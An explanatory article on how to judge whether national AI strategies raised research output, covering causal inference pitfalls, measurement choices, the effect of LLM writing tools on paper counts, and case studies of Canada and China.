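# Did national AI strategies increase research output, and how could we tell?

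## What national AI strategies are and what it means to say one caused research

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for artificial intelligence. It usually combines research funding with training, computing infrastructure and rules on how people may use the technology. Most observers count Canada's, launched in March 2017, as the first. Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 countries and territories for such plans and found that 95 countries had one by the end of 2025 (*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*). AI research grew quickly over the same years. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts roughly 102,000 English-language AI publications in computer science in 2013 and about 258,000 in 2024.

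AI research grew almost everywhere, and the growth began before the first national strategy. An increase in a country's research output after it adopted a strategy is therefore not enough to show that the strategy caused any of the increase.

### What governments put in them

Faveri and Bhasin count a document as a national AI strategy if it deals strictly with AI and covers the whole country. This excludes general digital plans with a chapter on AI, and plans for a single ministry or industry. By this definition, 49 countries had a strategy at the end of 2020 and 68 at the end of 2022, and another 30 were drafting one when the count reached 95. Totals vary by source, and Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) put the figure for December 2020 at just over 30.

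Rich countries with large universities mostly adopted strategies early. More than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Faveri and Bhasin's list of countries without a strategy now includes Afghanistan, Bolivia, Chad and Tuvalu, so it is hard to compare Germany or South Korea with a similar country that never adopted one.

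National AI strategies vary widely in content and funding. *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018) sorts the policies in the first 18 strategies into eight areas: scientific research, AI talent, general skills, industrial use, ethical standards, data and digital infrastructure, AI in government, and social inclusion. Industrial use was the top priority in eight of the strategies and research in seven. Nine had funding and specific policies at launch, while the other nine set out objectives for later. Budgets for the funded strategies ranged from under US$25 million in Australia to nearly US$2 billion in South Korea. A country can also fund AI research without a coordinated strategy. The United States and Russia had none at the time, but both paid for a great deal of AI research through their militaries.

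Support for research has since become nearly universal. Faveri and Bhasin found it in 71 of the 74 strategies they read in detail. Their coding records only whether a theme appears in the text, so a passing commitment to research labs counts the same as a billion-euro programme. Stanford HAI similarly warns that its own map of strategies records intent rather than progress.

The plans have also changed in kind, so anyone asking about the effect of Canada's AI strategy has to specify which one. The 2017 strategy put C$125 million mainly into academic talent and research centres, according to the OECD policy database entry *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (2025). The Government of Canada's new plan, *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), is largely about getting people to use AI. It aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, and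 it promises a supercomputer by 2031.

### How a strategy could raise research output

Project grants are the most direct instrument. They pay for doctoral students, assistants and equipment, so a group that gets one can usually hire more people and write more papers, unless the grant only replaces money the group would have found elsewhere.

Chairs and fellowships affect where researchers work. A government that pays for a professorship may keep a researcher who was about to leave or bring one in from abroad, and the national count of papers rises soon after the researcher moves. Training takes longer to raise the count. South Korea's early plan included six new graduate programmes as part of an effort to train 5,000 AI specialists, and students who start a doctorate under such a scheme may publish little for several years.

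Governments set up research institutes in the hope that researchers who share a building, students and industrial partners will do more together than they would apart. Canada set up three, and France announced €1.5 billion for a package that included a national network of them. Counting the papers that name an institute can overstate its effect, because existing professors can add the institute's name to their papers without changing anything about their work.

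Computing matters because many AI experiments cost more than a university group can afford. Europe and Central Asia had three state-backed AI supercomputers in 2018 and 44 in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. The number of papers that result depends on who gets time on the machines.

Rules can increase research by opening public data to researchers, or reduce it by taking up their time with compliance. In *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues studied AI policies and patents in 42 countries. They suspect that the emphasis on guidance and regulation in several European countries held inventors back there. They also describe how the mix of policies varies. The United States and the United Kingdom lean towards grants and fellowships, Japan and Germany towards research networks and computing, and China towards funding firms and building infrastructure. An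 average effect of "having a strategy" therefore combines the effects of quite different programmes.

### The number nobody can observe

Statisticians define a causal effect with what they call potential outcomes. Suppose a country could live through the same year twice, once with a strategy and once without. Write Y(1) for the number of AI papers its researchers publish with the strategy and Y(0) for the number they publish without it. The effect of the strategy on that country in that year is

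effect = Y(1) − Y(0).

At any given time, a country either has a strategy or does not, so an evaluator can observe its research output under only one of those conditions. For a country that adopted a strategy, the missing number is the counterfactual, Y(0), which is the output it would have had without the strategy. Better record-keeping cannot supply this number, so the evaluator has to estimate it from something observable, such as other countries, other fields or earlier years.

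Norland is an invented country whose researchers published 1,000 AI papers in 2017. Its government launched a national AI strategy in January 2018, and in 2025 its researchers published 2,000. The minister announced that the strategy had doubled the country's research. Here are three versions of what might have happened without the strategy.

| Papers in 2025 without the strategy | Papers in 2025 with it | Effect of the strategy |
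|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 2,000 | +400 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 2,300 | 2,000 | −300 |

Every row fits the published statistics equally well. If Norland would have reached 1,600 papers anyway, the strategy worked, but it accounts for only 400 of the 1,000 extra papers. If Norland would have reached 2,000 anyway, the strategy had no effect, because the same people would have written just as much with other funding. A strategy can also reduce output, since senior researchers may spend their time running new institutes, or funders may steer people into slower and riskier projects. Liu and colleagues report something similar for patents. Inventors' output kept growing in countries with AI policies, but more slowly than in countries without them.

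The growth the minister sees is a sum of two parts:

growth since 2017 = effect of the strategy + growth that would have come anyway.

The sum is 400 + 600 if the true effect is +400, and −300 + 1,300 if it is −300. The growth that would have happened anyway can easily be the larger part. Stanford HAI's publication counts imply that world output rose by about 8.8 percent a year between 2013 and 2024. At that rate, a country that only keeps pace with the world doubles its papers in a little over eight years, and Norland took eight. Its strategy may still have had an effect, because Norland might have fallen behind the rest of the world without one, and the world total includes many countries with strategies of their own.

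### What goes wrong when one country stands in for another

We can estimate what Norland would have published without its strategy from the output of a country that has none, but the estimate will be off if the two countries would have differed anyway. Suppose Westland has no strategy and published 1,500 papers in 2025, while Norland published 2,000. If Norland would have published 1,600 without its strategy, the strategy caused 400 of the 500-paper gap, and Norland would have led by the other 100 anyway.

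That spurious 100 comes from selection, because the countries that adopt a programme differ from those that do not. Governments tend to act where AI already looks promising. Liu and colleagues read the policy documents and found governments trying to exploit AI's potential, with little sign that they were trying to reverse a slump. In its 2017 plan, China noted that its AI research and patenting were already strong. The same difficulty arises inside countries. *Can Public R&D Drive AI Innovation?* (2025), a study of European regions, reports that three of them (Île-de-France, Oberbayern and Stockholm) account for 31 percent of AI patents. Public research money that goes to such places will coincide with high output whether or not it causes any. Selection can also make countries without a strategy look better by comparison. If a government acts because its best researchers are leaving, its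 strategy will look as though it failed.

Selection is one source of confounding, where another factor affects both whether a country has a strategy and how much research it produces. Existing expertise is a likely example. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) maps how close AI topics are to one another, based on how similar their authors are, and finds that countries still tend to develop along paths set by the map's structure. If a country's scientists already worked near the topics that boomed after 2017, its research would have grown faster with or without a strategy, and its government may also have been more inclined to write one.

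Even a perfectly matched comparison country can be misleading if the strategy affects that country too, which evaluators call interference. Suppose Norland hires researchers away from Westland, so that Norland gains 200 papers and Westland loses 200. The gap between them widens by 400, twice what Norland gained, because Westland now publishes less than it would have if neither country had a strategy. This is a realistic concern, since attracting talent was an explicit aim of Canada's 2017 programme. Interference can also hide an effect. If Norland's institutes release data and software that Westland's researchers use, both countries publish more and the gap understates the strategy's effect.

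Output also varies by chance, for reasons unconnected with policy, and a standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary as a result. Suppose an evaluator estimates Norland's effect at +400 papers with a standard error of 350. A conventional range of about two standard errors either side runs from −300 to 1,100, which covers every row of the table. A large dataset does not necessarily reduce this uncertainty. Liu and colleagues identified about 1.57 million AI patent filings, but they calculate their standard errors by country because countries adopt the policies, and there are only 42 of them. An estimate with a small standard error can still be wrong because of selection, confounding or interference.

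Evaluators can partly check all this with a placebo test, which runs the same analysis where no effect should exist. For example, they might assume that Norland's strategy began in 2012, or that a country without a strategy had one. If the analysis shows "effects" of 400 papers or more in six out of 20 countries without a strategy, finding 400 in Norland is weak evidence. Passing the test is reassuring but less conclusive than failing it, because a confounder that appeared only in 2018, such as a large company opening a laboratory in Norland's capital, would not show up in the earlier years.

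### Papers paid for, papers gained, papers moved

People who ask whether a strategy "worked" may be asking any of three questions. If we assume that the true effect in Norland was +400, we can use that example to see how much the answers differ.

To find out whether the money produced papers, Norland's funding agency searches papers' acknowledgements and finds 700 from 2025 that its programme paid for. This count is the easiest figure to collect and the one most likely to appear in an annual report, but it involves no comparison with what would have been published without the programme.

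Of the 700 papers, Norland's researchers would have written 300 anyway, on university budgets or other grants. The remaining 400 are the programme's additionality, the research that exists in Norland only because of the programme. A programme can lose additionality before anyone writes a paper, if a university cuts its own AI budget once the state provides funding, or if a government presents old commitments as part of a new plan. Canada's 2026 strategy includes more than C$2 billion in spending, but that sum is not a safe guide to how much changed. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) describes the strategy's contents as a mixture of new measures and ones the government had already announced.

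A country can gain more papers than the world does. Suppose 250 of the 400 papers came from researchers whom Norland recruited abroad and who would have written just as many where they were. The world then gains 150 papers, or somewhat more if their old universities filled the empty posts with people who would otherwise have left research. National statistics are poorly suited to measuring the world's gain. Stanford HAI credits a paper once to every country among its authors' affiliations, so a professor who takes a second, part-time post in Norland can raise Norland's count without writing anything new.

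Which answer matters depends on who is asking. A finance ministry that wants a domestic AI industry may be satisfied with the 400, wherever the researchers came from. Someone who funds research on the dangers of AI should care much more about the 150, because that research is useful whichever country it is done in.

To estimate how much research a country would have produced without its strategy, an evaluator can look at the country's own past, at countries that adopted a strategy later or never, at fields the government did not target, or at a weighted average of several other countries. Within one country, an evaluator can compare cities and universities that received money with those that did not, and grant winners with unsuccessful applicants. These comparisons measure different effects. Comparing grant winners with unsuccessful applicants can show a good deal about what the money did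 for the winners, but almost nothing about its effect on the world's total research output.

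## Choosing the start date, the size of the programme and the measure of research

Before making any of these comparisons, an evaluator has to decide when the strategy began, how large it was and what to count as research. The choice of start date alone can reduce the estimated effect of Norland's strategy from 400 papers a year to 250.

### When a strategy starts

Suppose Norland's government launched its strategy in January 2018 and ran its first grant competition in 2019. The winners hired staff in 2020, and from 2021 the programme added 400 papers a year. Suppose also that the evaluator knows how many papers Norland would have published without the programme. The average effect is 400 papers a year over 2021 to 2025, but 250 over 2018 to 2025, because the programme added no papers in the first three years.

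Dating the strategy too late also lowers the estimate. If the evaluator assumes a 2023 start and uses 2018 to 2022 as the baseline, the baseline includes two years of extra papers, and the estimate falls to 240.

The figures of 250 and 400 are both correct, but they measure different things. A minister deciding whether to announce another strategy should use the figure that includes the delay, while a funding agency may care more about the effect after funding begins. It is usually best to measure from the announcement, because universities sometimes hire in expectation of funding, and to report the effect year by year.

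Strategy documents are a poor guide to when money reached researchers. Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025), who contributed to the revision of Brazil's strategy, write in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that most strategies are aspirational and do not explain how the government will carry them out or track progress. Germany published an update with an analysis of its 2018 strategy after two years, but Canada published its first progress report in 2023, six years after launching its strategy. An evaluator will often have to work out the funding dates from grant records and government accounts.

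Reasonable start dates for the United States differ by several years. Liu and colleagues chose 2011, when the federal government launched the National Robotics Initiative, a research funding programme. They cite the government's 2016 National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which lists the initiative among the earliest relevant to AI, and the rise in the share of National Science Foundation awards going to AI research, from about 7 percent in 2010 to around 10 percent in 2012. The more obvious choice is 2016, the year of the plan, because a robotics programme is much narrower than a national AI strategy. Dutton counted the United States as still having no such strategy in 2018.

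Their data end in 2019, so a 2011 start gives nine years under the policy and a 2016 start gives four. The start date also determines whether the years from 2011 to 2015 count as treated. With a 2016 start, the United States is untreated in those years, and an evaluator could use it as a comparison for countries that acted earlier.

The end of a strategy is even harder to date than its start. After 2011 the American government added programmes on brain research, nanotechnology, strategic computing and big data, and China followed its 2016 plan for AI with a much larger one in 2017. Liu and colleagues treat every year after a country's first policy as a year under the policy. This is sensible because governments rarely stop funding AI once they have begun, but the estimated effect of the first programme then includes the effects of all later ones.

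### What the OECD database can and cannot supply

Researchers who need dates and budgets for many countries usually use the AI policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The database contains more than 1,000 policies from 69 countries. Each entry describes a policy and can include its type, the years it ran, its average annual budget and the groups it was meant to help, such as universities or start-ups.

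The raw list is much too broad for an evaluation. Its oldest entry dates from 1969, and some entries are general innovation policies. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, classify each policy description ten times and kept the policies it labelled both national and related to AI at least seven times. This filters out policies that the model classifies inconsistently, but someone still needs to check a sample by hand for mistakes it makes consistently. The size of the cleaned list is unclear, because they report 120 policies from 2011 to 2019 in one passage and 188 from 2006 to 2019 in another. The extra years explain the gap only if 68 of the policies date from before 2011.

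Budgets are the weakest part of the data. Many American entries had no budget, so Liu and colleagues' research assistants filled the gaps with federal figures for AI research outside defence. The annual averages are about US$6 billion for Saudi Arabia, $4.2 billion for the United Kingdom, $2.6 billion for China and $1.7 billion for the United States. The British figure is two and a half times the American one, probably because the governments counted different things and the American figure leaves out defence.

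An average also hides how a programme's spending builds up over time. A five-year programme worth $100 million has an average budget of $20 million a year even if it spends only $5 million in the first year. For an evaluation of research output, the most useful measure of size is the new money researchers received each year, divided by the number of researchers in the field. Few governments publish this figure. An evaluator who cannot reconstruct it may do better to record only whether a country had a funded programme than to rely on budgets that are not comparable.

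### Which papers are about AI

The simplest way to find AI papers is to search titles and abstracts for terms such as "neural network" or "machine learning". Anyone can check such a search, but the field's vocabulary changes. A list of terms from 2017 would miss a paper that mentions only large language models, while a longer list would pick up a hospital study that used standard software to sort X-rays.

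Another method is to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples and then scores new documents. The US patent office had already scored American patents on how likely they were to concern AI, with 0.5 as the cut-off. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on those labels to find similar patents elsewhere. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 would reclassify only 5 percent of patents, so the count does not depend much on that choice. But the definition behind the labels is broad, and may include work that a government seeking more AI research did not intend to promote. About a third of the American filings fall under "planning and control", which covers processes for choosing and carrying out activities to reach a goal.

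Counting the papers from a fixed list of publication venues avoids judging them one by one. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) counted 106,622 papers from 2000 to 2024 at 13 leading conferences, which they took from CSRankings, a ranking of computer science departments. Stanford HAI's broad count includes more than twice as many AI publications in 2024 alone. The conference papers have all passed demanding reviewers, and an author cannot get into the count by adding a fashionable word to a title. But a conference with limited room may accept a paper from Norland in place of one from Westland, so part of Norland's increase may be papers displaced from Westland. Venue lists also miss most AI research in medicine or engineering, and most research in countries that are only starting to develop the field.

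Measured growth in AI research can depend heavily on which subject label is counted. Researchers post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, usually before peer review, and list them under one or more subject categories. In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, the physicist Contaldi (2026) found that papers listed under artificial intelligence grew by 47 percent a year between January 2022 and November 2025, while those listed under machine learning grew by 18 percent. At those rates, the first category more than triples in three years, while the second grows by less than two-thirds.

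Some of that difference may come from relabelling, where researchers describe work they would have done anyway as AI. A national strategy gives them a reason to do this because it offers funding for AI. Suppose a group of statisticians in Norland published 300 papers in 2017, of which 50 counted as AI, and 300 papers in 2021, of which 150 did. Their AI output tripled while their total output stayed the same. Either they moved to new problems or they changed how they described the old ones. Experts could read a sample of papers from both years, without knowing the dates, and judge how much the work itself had changed. If the statisticians did move to new problems, the strategy may have achieved its aim, but the 100 extra AI papers replaced 100 papers on other subjects.

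The check for relabelling works only if the evaluator follows people who were publishing before the strategy and counts all their papers, because the evaluator cannot detect relabelling in a database that contains only AI papers.

### Sharing a paper between countries

When a paper has authors in more than one country, the evaluator has to decide how much credit each country gets. Whole counting, the method Stanford HAI uses, gives every country on the paper one credit. Fractional counting divides a single credit between them, usually in proportion to the number of authors in each. If a paper has two authors in Norland, one in Westland and one in a third country, Eastland, whole counting gives each country one credit, while fractional counting by author gives Norland half a credit and the other two a quarter each.

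| Country | Whole counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|
| Norland | 1 | 0.50 |
| Westland | 1 | 0.25 |
| Eastland | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total | 3 | 1 |

The choice between whole and fractional counting matters most when a strategy pays for international partnerships. Suppose Norland and Westland each produce 100 papers in a year, with no foreign co-authors. The next year they again produce 200 papers in total, but every paper has one author from each country. Each country's output doubles to 200 under whole counting but stays at 100 under fractional counting.

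Fractional counts therefore better measure how much research a country added, but whole counts are still useful for showing how many projects its researchers took part in. Neither method deals fully with professors who hold posts in two countries. Patent statistics often follow a different rule. For example, Liu and colleagues' country totals credit each filing entirely to the country where the lead inventor lives.

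### Citations, patents and people

Counting papers gives a minor result the same weight as a major one, so evaluators often count citations too, but these take years to accumulate. Liu and colleagues ended their patent data in 2019 and counted citations to the end of 2024, so that even the newest filings had five years to be cited. An evaluator who wanted five full years of citations at the end of 2026 would have to stop with papers from 2021, only four years into Norland's strategy.

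Citation habits change as well. Li and colleagues found that knowledge in all five areas of AI they studied had begun to spread faster, so a paper from 2020 may collect more citations in its first two years than an equally good one from 2005. Evaluators can correct for much of this by comparing each paper with others from the same field and year, for example by checking whether it is among the most cited 10%.

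Patents are closer to industrial use than papers are, but the number filed also depends on how strongly firms and governments encourage filing. China accounted for about half of the world's AI patent applications in 2019 and the United States for about a fifth, but China probably didn't do two and a half times as much AI research.

Counting the researchers a country trained, hired or kept is often the most direct test of a strategy that pays for chairs and doctorates. The count is a poor measure of what they discovered, but posts and doctorates are hard to relabel or produce quickly. The data are usually scattered across universities, which is one reason governments prefer to count papers. Pelissari and colleagues compared a Brazilian list of 56 possible indicators with the strategies of 13 countries and ended up with 30 that seemed feasible to collect.

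### Paper counts after 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers soon began to write with it. A paper now takes less work than it did when most national strategies began, so a rise in papers after 2022 may partly reflect better writing tools. These tools may have helped some countries and fields more than others, which makes evaluation harder.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, September 2026) repeats the best-known estimates. Researchers whose papers show signs of AI-written text post 36 percent more papers a month on arXiv, 53 percent more on bioRxiv, a biology archive, and 60 percent more on SSRN, which covers mainly the social sciences. The figures come from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 2.1 million papers posted up to June 2024. The team had GPT-3.5 rewrite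 older abstracts, compared the wording with the originals, and flagged later abstracts that resembled the rewrites. They counted researchers as users from their first flagged paper onwards and compared their output with that of similar researchers who had no flagged papers. They left out the core AI fields so that the boom in AI research would not inflate the result. They say their design does not establish cause.

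The differences between groups of researchers matter most when comparing countries. On arXiv, the estimated increase was 43 percent for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24 percent for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. As a rough illustration, if half the researchers in South Korea and half in Australia took up the tools, and these estimates applied to them, output would rise by about 22 percent in South Korea and 12 percent in Australia. An evaluator who ignored these differences could wrongly attribute the ten-point gap to South Korea's AI strategy.

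Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) think the method itself produces much of the increase. In their *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, they point out that a researcher who posts more papers in a month has more chances of being flagged. If *p* is the chance that the detector flags any one paper, the chance of at least one flag in a month with *n* papers is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

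With *p* at 20 percent, the chance of at least one flagged paper is 20 percent in a month with one paper and 49 percent in a month with three. The first flagged month therefore tends to be a busy one. The month before it has no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be quiet. As a result, output appears to rise from then on even if nothing has changed.

They checked this with placebo tests. Their reconstruction of the original analysis gave an average increase of about 43 percent. When they flagged papers containing the words "data", "paper" or "find" instead, they got about 45 percent. When they ran the original kind of detector on papers from January 2020 to June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, they still got about 12 percent.

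A reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), defends the link. It argues that if the tools do cause a surge in papers, almost any marker that becomes more likely with output will roughly identify who adopted them and when. A placebo that matches the real result would then not prove that the effect is zero. This answers the test with common words well, but it does less to explain the increase before ChatGPT, when there was no such surge. Some of the 36 percent is therefore probably an artefact, but nobody has established how much.

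Other evidence also suggests that the benefit varies by language. *Can GenAI Improve Academic Performance?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025) compared 8,120 social scientists who had started to use more AI-typical words with 24,360 similar colleagues who had not. The first group's output rose more, and the difference was especially large for early-career researchers and those from countries where English is not the main language. This method may share part of the problem, though, because someone who publishes more after 2022 also has more chances to use an AI-typical word.

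Contaldi reached a different result by counting only total submissions, without trying to detect AI text. ArXiv papers outside computer science grew by about 8 percent a year from 2022 to late 2025, much as they had before. If chatbots were making many scientists far more productive in those years, the effect was not visible in the totals. Growth picked up between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after companies released AI agents that could carry out long research tasks. Mathematics papers without a computer science listing rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. For Contaldi's own paper, an AI agent did the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, work that Contaldi would have expected to take at least a week.

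The AI categories showed no such jump. In the first nine months of 2025, papers listed under artificial intelligence grew by 41 percent and mathematics papers by 6 percent. In the same months of 2026, the figures were 43 and 44 percent. An evaluator who used mathematics to estimate how AI research would have grown without a strategy would find that AI's lead had vanished, although its own growth had hardly changed. Moderation may partly explain why AI papers did not jump too. The technology news site The Decoder reported that arXiv had tightened its handling of review and position papers in computer science, which moderators had previously let in at their discretion.

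On October 1, 2026, arXiv made a second rule change, limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026) called the limit a stopgap when announcing it for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions had doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

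Submissions to arXiv kept growing despite the limit, reaching a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit could still distort comparisons because it affects prolific groups most. It also applies to whoever submits the paper, so a group can avoid it by having different co-authors submit. Contaldi calculates that the limit could have displaced at most 23.5 percent of September's mathematics papers, the share with an author who appeared on three or more that month.

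For a strategy that began in 2017 or 2018, the safest approach is to end the main analysis in 2022 and show later years separately. This leaves about five years, enough for grants and new posts to have some effect. This approach doesn't work for the strategies that emerging economies adopted in 2024, because their entire record falls in the period when researchers had these tools. Evaluating those strategies will require measures other than preprints.

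Doctorates awarded and research posts filled are the most reliable measures, because universities still have to find the people and pay them. Counting the names on papers is no substitute. The number of different authors on arXiv's mathematics papers rose from 8,267 to 13,536 in a year, but the number of mathematics researchers did not grow by 5,000 in that time. Papers at top conferences are more reliable than preprints as long as the reviewing is sound, but Contaldi cites an estimate that AI wrote 21 percent of the reviews for one major machine-learning conference in late 2025. Citations fall somewhere in between. More papers bring more references, so raw totals rise, and only a paper's citation rank among others from its field and year still means much.

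### A checklist before estimating anything

- Record when the government announced the strategy, when it first paid researchers and when it added later programmes. Repeat the analysis with each plausible start date.
- Measure size by new money spent each year, and leave out funding that merely replaced an older programme.
- Fix the definition of an AI paper before looking at the results, apply it to every country and year, and try a second definition.
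- Report both whole and fractional counts.
- Follow researchers who were active before the strategy, and count all their papers.
- Give every paper the same number of years to collect citations.
- Show the result with data ending in 2022 beside the result with later data.
- Include at least one measure that AI cannot make cheaper, such as research posts filled.

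## Why growth after a strategy is weak evidence, shown on Canada and China

Once evaluators have chosen a start date and a definition of an AI paper, they can compare a country's output before and after its strategy. Output has nearly always risen, because AI research has grown almost everywhere since 2000. This global trend is a confounder because the success of AI in the 2010s both drew in more researchers and prompted governments to write strategies. Growth and strategies would therefore have appeared together even if no strategy had any effect.

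### Splitting growth into a world part and a national part

Counts of AI papers differ widely between databases. Digital Science, a research technology company, counted just under 10,000 in 2000 and 60,000 in 2024, according to Research Information's *China outpacing rest of the world in AI research*. Stanford HAI's count for 2024 is more than four times as high. But the two counts grew at similar rates, nearly 8 percent a year since 2000 for Digital Science and 8.8 percent a year since 2013 for Stanford HAI.

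A country's output is the world total multiplied by the country's share of it, so its growth also splits into two parts:

growth in a country's papers = growth in the world's papers × change in the country's share.

Each term is a ratio of the later year to the earlier one. Suppose the world published 100,000 AI papers in 2017, and Norland's 1,000 were 1 percent of them. At 8.8 percent a year, the world published about 196,000 in 2025, and Norland's 2,000 were 1.02 percent. Norland's doubling then splits into

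2.00 = 1.96 × 1.02.

If Norland's share had stayed the same, it would still have gained about 960 of its 1,000 extra papers. The other 40 came from a slight increase in its share.

Those 40 papers are the effect of the strategy only if Norland would have kept exactly 1 percent of the world total without one. If Norland would otherwise have published 1,600 papers, its share would have fallen to about 0.8 percent, and the strategy would have added 400 papers rather than 40. The split is still useful because it stops a minister from taking credit for all 1,000, but the evaluator still has to estimate what Norland's share, rather than its paper count, would have been without the strategy.

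### Why a share of the world total can mislead

Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, calculated each country's share of AI publications from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, using fractional counting. Canada's share fell from 3.32 percent in 2000 to 1.67 percent in 2025. Most of the fall came before the 2017 strategy, but the share also fell by almost a quarter between 2020 and 2025, which makes the strategy look like a failure.

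Shares add up to 100 percent, however, so when one country's share rises, the others' combined share falls by the same amount. If China published 50,000 more papers and every other country published the same number as before, the world total would rise from 100,000 to 150,000, and Norland's share would fall from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. China's actual rise was large enough to matter, so the last column below shows Canada's share of the papers from outside mainland China, calculated from Hung's figures.

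| Year | China, % of world | Canada, % of world | Canada, % of papers from outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.90 | 3.32 | 3.49 |
| 2005 | 18.29 | 3.05 | 3.73 |
| 2010 | 28.66 | 2.14 | 3.00 |
| 2015 | 17.02 | 2.20 | 2.65 |
| 2020 | 20.63 | 2.18 | 2.75 |
| 2025 | 35.91 | 1.67 | 2.61 |

Between 2020 and 2025, Canada's share of the world total fell by 23 percent, but its share of the total excluding China fell by only 5 percent. Between 2015 and 2020, when the strategy began, Canada's share of the world total fell slightly, while its share excluding China rose by about 4 percent. Hung's figures for 2025 are provisional because databases take time to add recent papers.

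Leaving China out does not solve the problem, because India's share also grew, and an evaluator who chooses which countries to exclude can influence the answer. Comparing two countries directly avoids having to exclude any. Dividing Canada's share by Britain's cancels out the world total and leaves the ratio of Canadian to British papers. On Hung's figures, Canada's output between 2015 and 2020 rose 5 percent relative to the United Kingdom's and 56 percent relative to France's, but fell 16 percent relative to that of the United States and 24 percent relative to South Korea's. China's rise does not directly affect these ratios, but whether Canada appears to have gained or lost ground depends on the comparison country.

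Missing data can also shift a country's share of papers. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39 percent of AI papers from 2024, and it thinks this jump reflects changes in the database's records. It puts China's share that year at 17.8 percent, while Hung puts it at 33.1 percent. Leaving out the papers with no known country raises Stanford HAI's figure to about 29 percent, so missing addresses explain most of the gap. The United States' share fell by three percentage points in the same year, and missing addresses may also explain some of that drop.

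### Canada's strategy and its budget

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit that receives federal money, began supporting AI research in 1983, when few people expected much from it. By the early 2010s, American technology companies were hiring the researchers it had backed. In March 2013, Google bought a start-up founded by Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto professor and pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students. Hemmadi (2022), in *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?*, describes how universities and companies then lobbied the government to help them keep such researchers. Canada therefore acted both because its AI research was strong and because its researchers were leaving. Both reasons are forms of selection, and they bias a before-and-after comparison in opposite directions.

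In July 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, chose Edmonton for its first foreign office, and in September Facebook announced a laboratory in Montreal. The strategy may have helped attract both companies, or they may have come for the researchers who were already there. Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, told Hemmadi that the university's core AI faculty had grown from about 10 to 35 in five years. Federal money, provincial money and DeepMind's arrival could all have contributed to that growth, but the totals do not show how much each one did.

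The strategy's first C$125 million went to CIFAR and covered 2017 to 2022. About 69 percent of it was for the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, five-year research positions at three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. In 2021 the government promised a further C$443.8 million for 2021 to 2031.

The second sum is three and a half times the first, but it covers twice as many years and much more than research. ISED (2022), an evaluation by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department in charge of the strategy, lists C$125 million for commercialisation, C$60 million for the institutes' work on developing and using AI, C$40 million for computing and C$8.6 million for standards. Another C$48 million is for CIFAR's general research programmes, which include quantum materials and genetics. Academic AI talent gets C$162.2 million, or about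 C$16 million a year. In the first four years of the strategy, the department paid CIFAR about C$16.5 million a year for its AI work. Yearly spending on academic talent therefore hardly changed, and an evaluator would be mistaken to treat 2021 as the start of a much larger research programme.

### What the government's evaluation found

The main official account of the second phase is ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025). It is dated January 2025 but covers the period through March 31, 2025, so the department cannot have finished it in January. In a June 2025 plan, ISED (2025) still listed the evaluation as continuing into the 2025–26 financial year, and its website lists the finished report under that year. Readers who rely on the printed date could mistake the 2024–25 results for forecasts.

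Researchers at the three institutes published between 1,164 and 1,402 peer-reviewed papers a year, against a target of 550. The institutes do a lot of research, and the target was low, but we can't tell from these counts how many of the papers depended on the strategy. About half of the institutes' revenue came from provinces, companies and fees, and in the department's earlier survey, 43 of 51 chairs also had grants from the federal research councils. If a professor had both a chair and a council grant, her papers counted towards the target even if the council grant had paid for them.

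ISED also reports that Canada ranked second in the world for AI papers per head in 2024. That rank may owe a great deal to research done in the decades before 2017. Without the rank for an earlier year, we can't tell whether Canada had moved up or down.

The figures for elite researchers do cover two dates, and they look much worse for Canada. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, ranked Canada second in 2019 for its concentration of top AI researchers and sixth in 2022. Canada's share of the top 0.5 percent fell from 10 percent to 3 percent over the same period. ISED says Canada's pool of AI researchers kept growing but other countries' pools grew faster. But even for Canada's number of elite researchers to stay level, the world's number would have had to more than triple in three years. It seems more likely that Canada lost some, or that the ranking is unstable. Either way, the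 fall does not prove that the strategy failed, because Canada might have kept even fewer without it.

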